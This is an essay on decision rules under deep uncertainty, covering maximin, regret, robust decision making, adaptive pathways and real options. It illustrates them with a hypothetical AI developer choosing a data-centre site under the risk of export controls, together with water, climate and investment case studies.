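Ellsberg imagined a defender of Savage's axioms objecting that this counts the worst possibilities twice, since the best estimate already includes them at their proper weight. His cautious decider replies that the estimate rests on very little: "I'd back it if we were betting with pennies". When the stakes are high, the decider also wants to know how much they might reasonably expect to lose. This reply is somewhat persuasive for a decision like a twenty-year lease. But the critic can fairly ask how to choose ρ, since events can't show that any value of it, or of Hurwicz's α, is wrong.

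Ellsberg insisted that this is conservatism, not pessimism. The decider acts as if the worst were somewhat likelier than the estimate implies, without believing that it is coming. He also noticed that the rule tends to favour carrying on as before, sometimes at high risk, because people usually feel they know the odds of a familiar course of action. A developer with years of experience at home may treat domestic rules as well understood when they have become as hard to predict as foreign ones. Anthropic, for example, received an order from its own country's Commerce Department in June 2026.

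### Harsanyi's objection

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what place they would have in it, and argued that they would use maximin. The economist John Harsanyi criticized maximin in a review of the book.

*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) gives the example of a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in New York, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires the New York job, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. People who took the rule seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

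Harsanyi's basic objection to maximin is that it makes the choice depend entirely on one unfavourable possibility, however improbable the person thinks it is. In the siting example, if the developer learned that the chance of a cut-off was one in a million, building abroad would have an expected value of 9.6 and waiting 5.6, but a developer following maximin would still wait.

One reply is that the traveller knows plane crashes are rare, whereas Wald recommended his rule for people who don't know the odds. According to Mandle's *Maximin rule of choice* (2015), Rawls recognised that maximin is not in general a suitable guide to choices under uncertainty.

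This reply protects maximin but leaves it with few uses. Ellsberg, who sympathised with cautious deciders, thought complete ignorance unrealistic, and wrote that choosing by maximin alone would mean ignoring likelihood judgments supported by evidence. A developer knows that countries don't routinely cut off foreign data centres, and it should use that knowledge. Maxmin expected utility and Ellsberg's rule are less vulnerable to this objection. If the developer becomes sure that the chance of a cut-off is tiny, its range of odds shrinks towards zero and both rules favour building abroad.

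### Dependence on the scenarios and the options

Under maximin, every listed scenario counts in full, so the choice depends heavily on which scenarios the planners include. If they leave out the foreign cut-off as too far-fetched, the worst payoff from building abroad becomes 9 and the developer builds there. If they leave out home limits instead, the worst payoff from building at home becomes 6 and the developer builds at home.

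Suppose they keep all three scenarios and add a fourth, in which rules stay open but power companies commit all their spare capacity within the year. If waiting scores −2 in that case and the other options score the same as under open rules, the developer builds at home. An executive who wants a particular answer could probably get it by arguing about which scenarios count as plausible.

All methods depend to some extent on which scenarios are listed, and an expected-value calculation that leaves out the cut-off will also favour building abroad. But a planner who averages can add an unlikely scenario with little effect on the scores. Giving the power shortage a fixed probability of 1%, for example, would lower the score for waiting by less than 0.1 billion. Maxmin expected utility also allows this if the range of odds reflects how unlikely the scenario is. Under maximin, planners can only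 include a scenario or exclude it, so they make a judgment about its probability without having to state or defend it.

Another weakness of minimax regret is that the regret from each option depends on the other options available. Suppose a landlord offers the developer a huge foreign campus, available only this year, that would pay 14 under open rules, 9 under home limits and −16 in a cut-off. The campus has a greatest regret of 22, so the developer turns it down. But the offer raises the best payoff under open rules from 10 to 14, which raises the greatest regret from waiting from 4 to 8. Splitting still has a greatest regret of 7, so the developer now splits the project instead of waiting. An offer it rejected has changed its choice, even though the payoffs from splitting and waiting are the same as before.

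Ellsberg identified a trade-off in choosing by regret. People who do so never break the sure-thing principle, because a payoff that all options share in some scenario produces no regret there, but they can't have one consistent ranking of options, which Savage's axioms also require. A defender might argue that a developer really has given up more by waiting if the huge campus was available. That justifies feeling worse about waiting, but it is less clear why it should make splitting the better choice. The developer can calculate regret with and without the options it would never take. If its choice changes, it shouldn't rely on regret alone.

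### When pessimism is most defensible

Rawls thought maximin was sensible when the decider has reason to distrust any probability estimate, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and would find the worst results of the other options unacceptable. Harsanyi agreed that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but said it does so only when those decisions come close to maximizing expected utility. If a loss would be ruinous, for example, the decider can give it a very low utility and calculate expected utility as usual.

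That is a strong argument against maximin as a general theory, but the rule still has some practical use. To justify the cautious choice by averaging over outcomes, a developer needs a probability for the disaster and a number for how bad it would be, and people within the company may agree on neither. If the safe option gives up little in every scenario, they can choose it without settling that disagreement. They can estimate that loss fairly well without forecasting anything.

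Compared with building abroad, waiting costs the developer in the siting example 4 billion under open rules or home limits and saves it 10 billion in a cut-off. That is expensive insurance if the developer could absorb an 8 billion loss. Anthropic takes in about twice that in half a year, so such a loss would hurt but probably not destroy it. A smaller developer that had borrowed heavily to build one foreign site would have a much better reason to wait.

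A large developer is more likely to be ruined by trouble with many contracts at once than with a single one. A war or export rule that closed several of Anthropic's sites together could cost it far more than 8 billion. Planning for the worst case therefore makes more sense for limiting how much a company commits to any one region than for choosing each site. It also makes more sense against an adversary looking for the weakest point, such as a thief trying to steal model weights, than against officials who may have no interest in harming the developer.

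## The case for plans that hold up across many scenarios

Weighing scenarios by probability requires estimates that a developer may not trust, and guarding against the worst outcome makes the choice depend on which scenarios the developer includes. Around 2000, researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed robust decision making (RDM), which starts from a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts test the plan on hundreds or thousands of simulated scenarios, find the conditions under which it fails, and use them to improve it. Advocates of RDM usually judge plans by "robust satisficing", which means accepting any plan that meets a set standard in a wide range of scenarios instead of seeking the best one.

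### Running the analysis backward

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes RDM as ordinary analysis run backward. Analysts normally make a prediction and then look for a plan that suits it. In RDM they start with a plan, often the current one, and ask what would have to be true for it to be the wrong choice. In the siting example, the switching point answers this question for the plan to build abroad, which is better than building at home unless the chance of a foreign cut-off, q, is above about 28%.

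One case is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. Its 2005 plan aimed to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, and did not consider climate change. RAND helped the agency revisit the plan in 2007.

The work began with agreeing on goals, uncertainties and possible actions. The agency decided to count the plan as failing in any case where its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. RAND then simulated the plan up to 2030 in 200 cases, each with its own assumptions about the climate, the economy and the agency's ability to carry out its plans. The plan failed in nearly 120 of them.

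The next step, scenario discovery, uses statistics to look for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes. Of six uncertain factors, only three mattered, and only in combination: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it seeping into underground reserves, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water. If any one of these didn't happen, the plan would probably do fairly well.

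The agency then considered a revised plan that kept the same early investments but added a check every five years on the gap between projected supply and demand, with further action if the gap passed a set limit. This cut the failures from nearly 120 to about 30. A longer list of early measures would have removed almost all the remaining failures but would have been harder to carry out. The managers therefore chose to add only more recycling and more storage of surplus water for dry years, which left 25 failures.

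The drop from 120 to 25 failures occurred in RAND's model, so it shows that the revised plan works better against the problems included in the model, but not how well it would work against others.

Another of RAND's cases is closer to a developer's problem because it concerns what a government will do. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government guaranteed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. When Congress debated renewing the guarantee in 2007, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that without the guarantee, a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND varied that payment from none to all of the uninsured losses, along with 16 other factors, and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money under most assumptions. Congress renewed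 it. A developer's financial plan probably contains several assumptions that a government will keep to its current policy, and these are easy to overlook.

### Taxes, subsidies and 1,611 futures

Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, asked whether governments should fight climate change with carbon taxes alone or also subsidise low-emission energy technologies. Subsidies waste money if firms would adopt the technologies anyway, but are useful if early adopters bring costs down or show others that the technologies work.

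A computer model simulated many firms that choose between energy technologies and learn from one another's experience. It had more than 40 parameters, several of them very uncertain. A search program found 1,611 plausible sets of parameter values. Each set reproduced the energy mix and emissions of 1995, and none let new technologies spread faster than energy technologies had in the past.

Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-emission technologies, and a combination of the two, all of which could adjust over time. The tax started at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5% a year, but fell back to its starting level if the world economy stopped growing. The subsidy began at 40% of the technology's cost and ended permanently if low-emission technologies reached half the market, or if they had less than a fifth of it after 15 years.

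They measured each strategy's regret in economic output between 1995 and 2045. Results in 15 dimensions are hard to read, so they varied the five parameters that mattered most and held the rest at their averages. Taxes alone did best when firms had similar preferences and learned little from each other, and when costs fell little as a technology spread. When these effects were larger, taxes combined with subsidies did better. Subsidies alone never did well.

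Probabilities entered the analysis only then. A government should prefer the combination if it thinks there is at least about a one-in-three chance that these effects are important. Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 50% or 80% can therefore still agree on the policy.

Finally, Robalino and Lempert checked about 5,000 points across the full range of parameters for counterexamples. Taxes alone did better in only a few other kinds of case, such as when firms learned nothing from each other. Robalino and Lempert acknowledged that their search could have missed some cases, and that they couldn't match every part of their model to real data.

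A developer's model of export policy would have less evidence behind it. Robalino and Lempert could discard parameter sets that failed to reproduce the energy market of 1995, but the record of export controls on AI models is too short to rule out many.

### Tolerated regret in the siting example

Three scenarios are enough to show how the choice works, but a real RDM study of the training site would use thousands, varying the date and length of a cut-off, the rent still owed and the price of power. It might find that building abroad fails only if a cut-off comes in the first four years and lasts more than a year.

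Suppose the developer counts a plan as passing a scenario if its regret there is no more than a fixed amount. The table shows how many of the three scenarios each plan passes.

| Option | Regret (open rules, home limits, cut-off) | Passes with tolerated regret of 4 | Passes with tolerated regret of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build at home | 4, 8, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Build abroad | 0, 0, 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Split between the two | 2, 4, 7 | 2 | 1 |
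| Wait a year | 4, 4, 4 | 3 | 0 |

If the developer tolerates a regret of up to 4 billion dollars, waiting is the only option that passes in every scenario. If it tolerates only 3 billion, waiting passes in none, and building abroad does best, passing in two of the three. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the RDM literature on how small a "small" regret has to be, so the developer would have to choose the threshold itself.

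RDM is more useful for improving options than for ranking them. Building abroad fails only in a cut-off, when the developer has chips but nowhere to run them. The developer could therefore build abroad and also pay to reserve power at home. Suppose the reservation costs 2 billion in every scenario. In a cut-off, it lets the developer quickly set up at home with the chips it already owns, recovering 9 billion. The new plan pays 10 − 2 = 8 billion under open rules, 9 − 2 = 7 billion under home limits and −8 + 9 − 2 = −1 billion in a cut-off.

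Splitting yields 8, 5 and −1, so the new plan matches it in two scenarios and beats it in the third. The developer can therefore drop splitting without estimating any odds. If open rules and home limits share the remaining probability 5 to 3, as before, the new plan also has the highest expected value of all the options when q is between 22% and 33%. That range includes the old switching point of 28%, where the choice between the two sites was hardest. The lower end of the range doesn't depend on the 5 to 3 ratio. If the developer is sure that home limits will come unless a cut-off does, the upper end rises to 40%, where waiting overtakes the new plan. If it is sure that rules will stay open unless there is a cut-off, the range vanishes.

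The new plan also makes it easier for people who disagree about the odds to agree on what to do. Suppose again that the finance chief puts the chance of a cut-off at 15% and the policy chief puts it at 45%. The next table uses each chief's odds to show how much lower each plan's expected value is than that of the plan the chief would choose.

| Plan | Given up at 15% (billions) | Given up at 45% (billions) |
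|---|---|---|
| Build at home | 2.6 | 0 |
| Build abroad | 0 | 3.3 |
| Split between the two | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Wait a year | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Build abroad, reserve power at home | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Neither chief would choose the reserved-power plan if deciding alone, but both think it would cost at most 1.2 billion, and at least one of them expects each other plan to cost more. RAND reports a similar effect at the water agency, where the revised plan won support even from people who doubted climate change. Lempert (2025) argues more broadly in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that such methods can repair the "fractured conversations" among policy experts, decision-makers and the public.

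The plan still has a regret of 7 in a cut-off, so a developer that insists on a regret of at most 4 in every scenario would have to wait or keep looking for a better revision.

### Signposts, triggers and pathways

The reserved power helps only if the developer starts using it in time. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) offers a method for planning such changes. The planner decides now what to do first, what to monitor, and what to do later if things change. A signpost is an indicator the planner monitors, and a trigger is the value of that indicator that sets off an action agreed in advance. At the water agency, the signpost was the gap between projected supply and demand, and the trigger was the preset limit.

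Each action in such a plan has a "sell-by date", the point at which it no longer meets the plan's goals. This date varies by scenario, so planners run many scenarios to estimate it. They then draw a diagram like a metro map, in which each line is an action, the end of the line is its sell-by date, and transfer stations show which actions can follow. A pathway is one route through the map.

Haasnoot and colleagues tried this on the Rhine delta in the Netherlands, using simplified assumptions. A plan succeeded if, for a century, it prevented floods and kept water shortages to about once in ten years or less. They estimated that the existing plan would work for about 30 years, and that modest improvements would add about ten. The map also showed where one choice rules out others. The Dutch could cope with a higher sea by letting a large lake, the IJsselmeer, rise with it, or by keeping the lake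 at its current level and installing big pumps. If they chose the pumps, they could no longer store extra fresh water by raising the lake.

The method also includes steps to take in advance. Hedging actions, such as reserving power at home, reduce the damage if things go wrong. Shaping actions make trouble less likely. For example, a developer might ask officials for a licence exemption before signing a foreign lease.

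Rules change much faster than sea levels. For the delta, a rough date was enough, such as a sell-by date 40 to 60 years away, with an average of 50. The November 2026 chip rule took effect three days after BIS filed it, so a developer that used publication as its trigger would have had almost no time to act. It would need earlier signals, such as longer waits for chip licences, the departure of key officials, or troops massing near the host country.

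Early signals are less reliable. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that false alarms make a trigger less credible and create pressure to relax it, while missed warnings let harm build up. Keeping indicators up to date also takes staff and money, and without those resources monitoring becomes occasional. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, adds that where governments keep their intentions secret, a signpost may change only when it is already time to react.

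In the siting example, if late warning means the developer recovers only 5 billion after a cut-off instead of 9, the reserved-power plan pays −5 in that scenario. The plan then beats building abroad only if q is above 40%, and building at home only if q is below 24%, so it is never the best choice. It is best for some values of q only if the developer recovers more than about 7 billion. Before paying for a reservation, the developer should work out how quickly it could move, perhaps by rehearsing the move.

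### Does counting scenarios bring probabilities back in?

Mogensen and Thorstad question the claim by RDM's advocates that it avoids unfounded probabilities. If a plan is robust because it passes in most scenarios, someone has to define "most", and simply counting scenarios treats each one as equally likely. They note that three operations researchers, Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, admitted in 1972 that their own measure of robustness was equivalent to assuming equal probabilities.

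The siting example supports the objection. With a tolerated regret of 3, building abroad passes in two scenarios and building at home in one. If the planners divide the foreign cut-off into a licence dispute and a missile strike, with the same payoffs, building at home passes in both, and the options tie at two scenarios each. If they add seizure by the host government as a third kind of cut-off, building at home wins by three to two, even though the planners have learned nothing new about the world.

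Advocates can compare plans across probabilities instead of scenarios, and prefer the plan whose expected value is acceptable across most of the plausible range. Suppose the developer thinks q is between 10% and 50% and wants an expected value of at least 5 billion. The reserved-power plan meets that target across about half of the range, building abroad across two-fifths, and building at home across less than a tenth. But this comparison gives every percentage point in the range equal weight. By the argument that Mogensen and Thorstad trace to Savage, a developer that held those weights should average them and act as if q were 30%.

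Their reply draws on Joyce's view that no single figure between 10% and 50% need be the right one. On this view, the weights measure only how much of the developer's opinion favours a plan, not the probability that a figure is right. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade. They also point out that writers on RDM often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a right figure. The reply also can't justify counting scenarios, because exactly one scenario will come true.

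The objection is strongest against the rule of choosing whichever plan passes most often, and has little force against the rest of the method. Analysts can find without weights that the water plan failed when three conditions coincided, or that reserving power at home is at least as good as splitting in every scenario. Lempert and his co-authors wrote in 2006 that RDM "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider. On that reading, a developer should use a count to find weaknesses. If its final choice still depends on the odds, it should say so and state the range of odds in which the choice holds.

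### Is "good enough" good enough?

The philosopher Michael Slote argued that a person may sometimes choose a satisfactory outcome while knowing that a better one is available. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that robust satisficing has a similar problem, because it might allow a government to choose any climate policy that keeps emissions and costs acceptable in enough futures, even if another policy would do better in all of them.

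A developer could make the same mistake if it accepted any plan that never loses more than 1 billion. Building at home, splitting, waiting and the reserved-power plan all meet this standard in every scenario. The developer could therefore choose splitting, even though the reserved-power plan is at least as good in every scenario and better under home limits.

Mogensen and Thorstad answer that robust satisficing can be a test that every plan must pass, rather than a complete rule for choosing one. The developer first removes the plans that fail the standard, then removes any that another plan matches or beats in every scenario, and chooses among the rest on other grounds. In this case, that leaves building at home, waiting and the reserved-power plan. This is a sensible repair, but the developer still needs a way to make the final choice.

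They also recommend a fixed standard, such as a maximum loss, over the tolerated regret that RDM studies usually use. If the options include the huge foreign campus that upset minimax regret, waiting no longer passes in every scenario with a tolerated regret of 4. With a maximum loss of 1 billion, the verdict on waiting is the same with or without the campus.

Advocates of using regret reply that decision-makers don't want to look foolish later for having turned down better alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give this less weight, particularly for catastrophes, which are just as bad when no available choice would have prevented them. Developers have a similar reason to judge large losses by a fixed standard, since they will owe their creditors the same amount whatever the other sites would have earned.

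### How far anyone has tried this on AI

Most of the applications described so far concern water, energy or insurance. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, even established methods of risk management and safety engineering have had comparatively limited use in frontier AI. Work on applying RDM to AI consists mainly of proposals. Mengesha recommends it for frontier developers' safety policies. These policies already contain internal triggers, such as test results that require stronger safeguards, but they lack signposts outside the company and responses agreed with others.

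Mengesha also proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file "if-then" plans for a shared set of scenarios. The plans would name the thresholds for action, the actions and the resources set aside for them. The registry is meant to coordinate responses to AI-related crises, but it would also give developers better signposts if agencies filed their plans for restricting exports or model access. Mengesha notes that strategic ambiguity preserves companies' bargaining power, and governments may be reluctant to file such plans for the same reason.

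*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends RDM to governments that must choose which emergency capabilities to pay for. It suggests favouring capabilities that are useful in many futures and those that protect cheaply against the most severe ones. It also suggests reviewing the choice whenever conditions reach agreed signposts. The LessWrong proposal calls for software that would generate tens of thousands of scenarios for AI policy organisations. Its author had not seen anyone apply this kind of modelling to AI governance. Nobody seems to have published an RDM study of where a developer should build or when it should release a model.

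Haasnoot and colleagues cite an earlier argument that following a single plan over time can't prove that a planning method works, because there is no competing plan to compare it with. Mogensen and Thorstad add that robust decision making (RDM) is too new to have a track record on long-term policy, so the case for it has to rest mainly on whether its reasoning is sound.

Simulation also can't supply events that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that frontier AI involves "radical uncertainty", the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's term for situations where people can't conceive of all the relevant events. An RDM model can reveal surprising combinations of the factors its builders included, but it can't include factors they left out. A developer that had modelled export policy in early 2026 would probably have varied the rules on chips, and could have run a million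 scenarios without any resembling the June order to Anthropic.

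## The case for delaying what cannot be undone

Developers whose simulations had included nothing like the June order to Anthropic could still read about it once it arrived. A developer that can put off a commitment until after such news doesn't need to have foreseen it. Economists call this freedom a real option, the right but not the duty to make, delay, expand or abandon an investment later, and they treat it as an asset with a price. Signing a twenty-year lease gives up the right to wait, so the benefits of the lease have to cover the value of that right as well as the rent.

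### Why commitments should clear a higher bar

The idea came partly from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that people should develop wild land more slowly when its future value is uncertain and development can't be reversed, even if they are not risk-averse. People who wait a year before flooding a valley can change their minds if they learn that it is more valuable wild, which they can't do once it is flooded. A comparison of average costs and benefits misses this advantage if it treats the choice as now or never.

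*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) applies the same reasoning to a company. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory's output is worth $1,100 on average, so building now yields a profit of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, it has a 50% chance of paying $800 for a factory then worth $1,650. That chance is worth $386 in today's money, so the firm should wait.

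Building now therefore has two costs, the $800 price of the factory and the $386 option that the firm gives up. Together they exceed $1,100. Under the usual rule, the firm would build any factory that costs less than $1,100, but Pindyck calculates that it should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642. The two limits differ because the firm can postpone the investment but cannot undo it. If the firm could sell the factory back for $800 next year, it would have no reason to wait.

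Pindyck notes that governments can make an investment irreversible, for example through capital controls that stop foreign investors from selling their assets. An export control could likewise make a developer's investment in foreign chips irreversible if it prevented the developer from moving or reselling them.

The economist Ben Bernanke had already put the rule in a form that is easier to apply. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concludes that a firm should invest now only if delay would cost more than the expected loss from investing too early. That loss is the probability that next period's news will show the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. In the widget example, delay costs about $27, which is the lost $100 sale minus the interest saved on $800. Investing now carries a 50% chance of a mistake that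 costs $227 in today's money, or $114 on average. The firm therefore gains the difference, $86, by waiting.

Under Bernanke's rule, only possible bad news matters in deciding whether to wait, because good news would confirm the decision to invest. Uncertainty is a reason to wait only if it is likely to shrink soon. It can therefore make sense to delay a project with a very large average profit and go ahead with one whose average profit is small.

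Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) was the first detailed account of this approach to companies' investment decisions, including hiring and product development.

### What waiting is worth in the siting example

Suppose again that the chance of a foreign cut-off is 20%, with open rules at 50% and home limits at 30%. A developer that knew the scenario before building would build abroad under open rules or home limits, and at home in a cut-off. It would earn 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.9 billion dollars on average. If it chooses now, it can earn at most 6.1 billion on average, by building abroad. Waiting to learn the scenario is worthwhile only if the delay costs less than the difference of 2.8 billion. In the example the delay costs 4 billion, so the developer should build abroad now.

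Bernanke's rule gives the same threshold of 2.8 billion. Building abroad is a mistake only in a cut-off, which has a 20% chance of happening and would leave the developer 14 billion worse off than building at home. Learning only whether rules will stay open or home limits will come is worth nothing, because the developer should build abroad in either case.

The calculation still needs probabilities because it averages over scenarios, as in the case for weighing them by probability, but it also includes the value of being able to respond to news. The table shows how the threshold changes with the chance of a cut-off if the probabilities of the other two scenarios stay in a ratio of 5 to 3.

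| Chance of a cut-off | Best immediate choice | Most that waiting to learn is worth (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Build abroad | 1.4 |
| 20% | Build abroad | 2.8 |
| 28.2% | Either site | 3.9 |
| 40% | Build at home | 3.3 |
| 50% | Build at home | 2.8 |

Waiting is worth most when the two sites look equally good, because news is then most likely to change the choice. A rough idea of the odds may be enough to decide. If the developer thinks the chance of a cut-off is between 10% and 50%, it should wait if delay costs less than 1.4 billion and build now if delay costs more than about 3.9 billion. It needs a better estimate of the odds only if the cost falls between those two figures.

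Firms can sometimes use market prices instead of odds to value an option. Pindyck shows that a firm could combine its option on the factory with a bet against the price of 8.5 widgets, creating a package that would be worth the same next year whether the price rose or fell. Because the package carries no risk, it must earn the ordinary rate of interest, which implies that the option is worth $386. A developer can't do this for export policy unless somebody trades an asset whose price moves with the chance of a cut-off. Without one, Pindyck advises calculating the average result of each strategy directly, which requires odds.

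The 2.8 billion threshold also assumes that a year of waiting reveals the scenario completely. A forecast that was right four times out of five about whether a cut-off is coming would be worth about 1.4 billion to the developer, half as much as certainty.

Waiting helps even less when the danger is spread over a long contract. If the 20% chance of a cut-off is spread evenly over a twenty-year lease, the developer has only a 1% chance of seeing one during a year's delay, and waiting would be worth about 0.14 billion. After a year without a cut-off, the developer would face much the same risk over the next twenty. A developer therefore has a good reason to wait for a licence decision due in March, but a much weaker one to wait until a region seems safe from war.

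### Options to stage, expand, switch and abandon

Waiting delays the whole project, but a developer can also commit to part of a project or pay for a way out. The next table compares five options at a 20% chance of a cut-off. The gain is the average improvement over building abroad now, before subtracting the option's cost. The figures for expanding and abandoning are new and, like the rest of the example, invented.

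| Option | What the developer does | Cost (billions) | Average gain (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Delays the whole project for a year | 4 | 2.8 |
| Stage | Builds half abroad now and places the other half in a year | 2 | 1.4 |
| Expand | Pays to hold neighbouring land that would earn 2 more under open rules | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Switch | Reserves power at home, which recovers 9 in a cut-off | 2 | 1.8 |
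| Abandon | Pays extra rent for a break clause that cuts the loss in a cut-off from 8 to 3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

At these prices, only the options to expand and abandon are worth buying. Staging looks poor because, in the table, delaying half the project costs half the full delay penalty. If the first half served the most profitable customers, delaying the second half might cost much less. If that delay cost 1 billion instead of 2, the staged plan would be worth 6.5 billion on average, more than building everything abroad at once.

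Pindyck argues that options to expand make up a substantial part of most firms' market value. They are easy to overlook because they add nothing to revenue until the firm uses them.

The developer can't add these gains together, because the options protect against some of the same losses. With the break clause, the mistake of building abroad in a cut-off costs 9 billion instead of 14 billion, so waiting is worth only 1.8 billion. A developer with good exit terms can therefore commit sooner. Anthropic's ninety-day exit from its SpaceX contract is one such term, although SpaceX has the same right to exit.

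Leaving can also be hard to undo. If a developer gives up a site at the first sign of trouble, another company may take it, and the developer will have lost the chance to benefit if things improve. Pindyck describes hysteresis, in which an effect outlasts its cause. For example, foreign companies that entered the US market when the dollar was strong may stay after it weakens. A developer might likewise stay at a foreign site that it would not choose if it were starting now.

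The economist Delaney points out that most models of irreversible investment also leave out the time between paying for a project and using it. A developer that orders computing capacity more than a year ahead, as Anthropic does, learns a good deal while it builds. If the contract lets it stop partway at a tolerable cost, it may learn as much by starting now as by waiting, and it will have a site sooner if all goes well.

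### Waiting with worst-case odds

Nishimura and Ozaki's *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (2002; final version 2007) examines how the value of waiting changes when a firm has a range of odds instead of one estimate. The firm follows maxmin expected utility, so it judges each plan by its lowest average profit across that range.

In their simple model, a firm owns a patent and can build a factory this year or next. Next year will bring either a boom, in which the factory earns more than it cost, or a slump, in which it earns less, so a firm that waits will build only in a boom. Suppose the factory costs 100 and earns 30 this year. Next year, the last in the model, it earns 150 in a boom and 50 in a slump. The table ignores interest, and its first two rows put the chance of a boom at 50%.

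| Situation | Build now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings next year of 150 or 50 | 30 | 25 | Build now |
| More risk: earnings of 180 or 20 | 30 | 40 | Wait |
| Vaguer odds: 150 or 50, chance of a boom between 30% and 70% | 10 | 15 | Wait |

Greater risk and vaguer odds both lead the firm to wait, but for different reasons. When earnings are more spread out, waiting lets the firm collect the larger gains and avoid the larger losses, so the patent's value rises from 30 to 40. When the odds are vague, the cautious firm assumes that the chance of a boom is only 30%. Building now and waiting both look worse, but building now loses more value because it exposes the firm to the slump, and the patent's value falls to 15. Vague odds therefore make a cautious firm willing to pay less for an opportunity, even though it holds on to it for longer.

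Nishimura and Ozaki get similar results when profits grow at an uncertain rate over many years. *Robust Investment Decisions and The Value of Waiting to Invest* explains that their method replaces the best estimate of the growth rate with the worst plausible one, then solves the problem as usual. Nishimura and Ozaki also assume that the worst case is the same whether the firm works it out step by step or all at once. Without a condition like this, the firm might plan to build next year if profits rise, then refuse when they do. Elga's bettor also had trouble making separate choices fit together.

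Vague odds don't always favour delay. In an earlier model of job searches, Nishimura and Ozaki found that vague odds make a cautious worker accept a job sooner. Accepting a job ends the worker's uncertainty, while a firm that builds a factory takes uncertainty on. Even for the factory, vague odds favour delay only if the firm is safe while it waits.

Waiting still carries some risk, and a developer usually has more than one place to build. In the siting example, building abroad beats waiting if the chance of a cut-off is 20%. If the chance could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, a cautious developer would rather wait than build abroad, as Nishimura and Ozaki would predict, but would rather build at home than do either. Their model doesn't include that last option because it has no second site.

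### Rules that change in jumps

Most of the theory was developed for prices, which move a little all the time. Hassett and Metcalf (1994), in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, point out that tax rates usually stay the same for years and then change in large jumps. Using otherwise similar models of irreversible investment, they find that more uncertainty delays investment when taxes drift like prices, but can hasten it when taxes jump, because firms consider how likely the next jump is.

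A firm has less reason to wait when it benefits from a rule that might disappear and probably won't get much better next year. Suppose the host country offers the developer a tax break of 3 billion, paid when it signs for the foreign site. If the offer is permanent, waiting to learn which scenario holds is worth 2.2 billion, compared with 2.8 billion without the tax break, because the payment reduces the loss in a cut-off. If the offer has a 40% chance of ending within the year, waiting is worth only about 1.2 billion. By the same reasoning, a firm that faces a bad rule has more reason to wait if the rule may soon end.

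In the 1999 published version of their paper, Hassett and Metcalf simulate investment across the whole economy. They find that uncertainty reduces investment when policy changes gradually but can increase it when policy changes suddenly.

Export rules for AI also change in jumps, but this result may not apply to them. A firm that receives a tax credit can usually keep the money after the government ends the scheme, but a developer that builds early may still lose the ability to import replacement chips or serve foreign customers. The argument for hurrying is strong only if the developer can lock in the favourable treatment, for example because a new rule exempts existing sites.

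Policy can also lower a project's average return, which is a separate problem from timing. The economists Brusco and Glass show that uncertain taxes discourage investment if they tend to be high when investment is most productive. Export controls on AI could reduce returns in this way even if the developer waited, since governments have most reason to restrict models when those models are most capable and therefore most valuable to the developer.

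### A pause and then a boom

*Wait-and-see* (Stokey, 2016) studies a firm that expects one tax reform on a known date but doesn't know what the new rate will be. New projects, such as shop locations, arrive at a steady pace. Nobody else can take them, and the firm can store them for later. It must decide once and for all how much to invest in each project, and the cost rises more than proportionally with the amount. The firm can save cash but can't borrow.

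Stokey proves that the firm always stops investing for some time before the reform, unless it is certain of the new rate. Waiting lets the firm choose a better size for each project once it knows the rate. Suppose it holds back the projects from the last few days before the reform. Halving that period halves both the number of projects held back and the average delay, so the firm loses a quarter as much revenue but keeps half the benefit of choosing the right size. The benefit therefore exceeds the loss when the pause is short enough.

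After the reform, the firm uses its stored projects and investment jumps. In Stokey's numerical example, the tax rate is 25% and will change in six months to either 15% or 35%. The firm invests nothing until then and gets about 91% of what it would gain from knowing the new rate in advance, although Stokey notes that this gain is small.

When Stokey makes the date of the reform random, the firm pauses if the reform is likely to come soon, but not if it is far off. The promised replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule had no fixed date, so a developer that stopped all foreign building to wait for it could have waited a long time. A developer has a better reason to pause if it knows when officials will decide.

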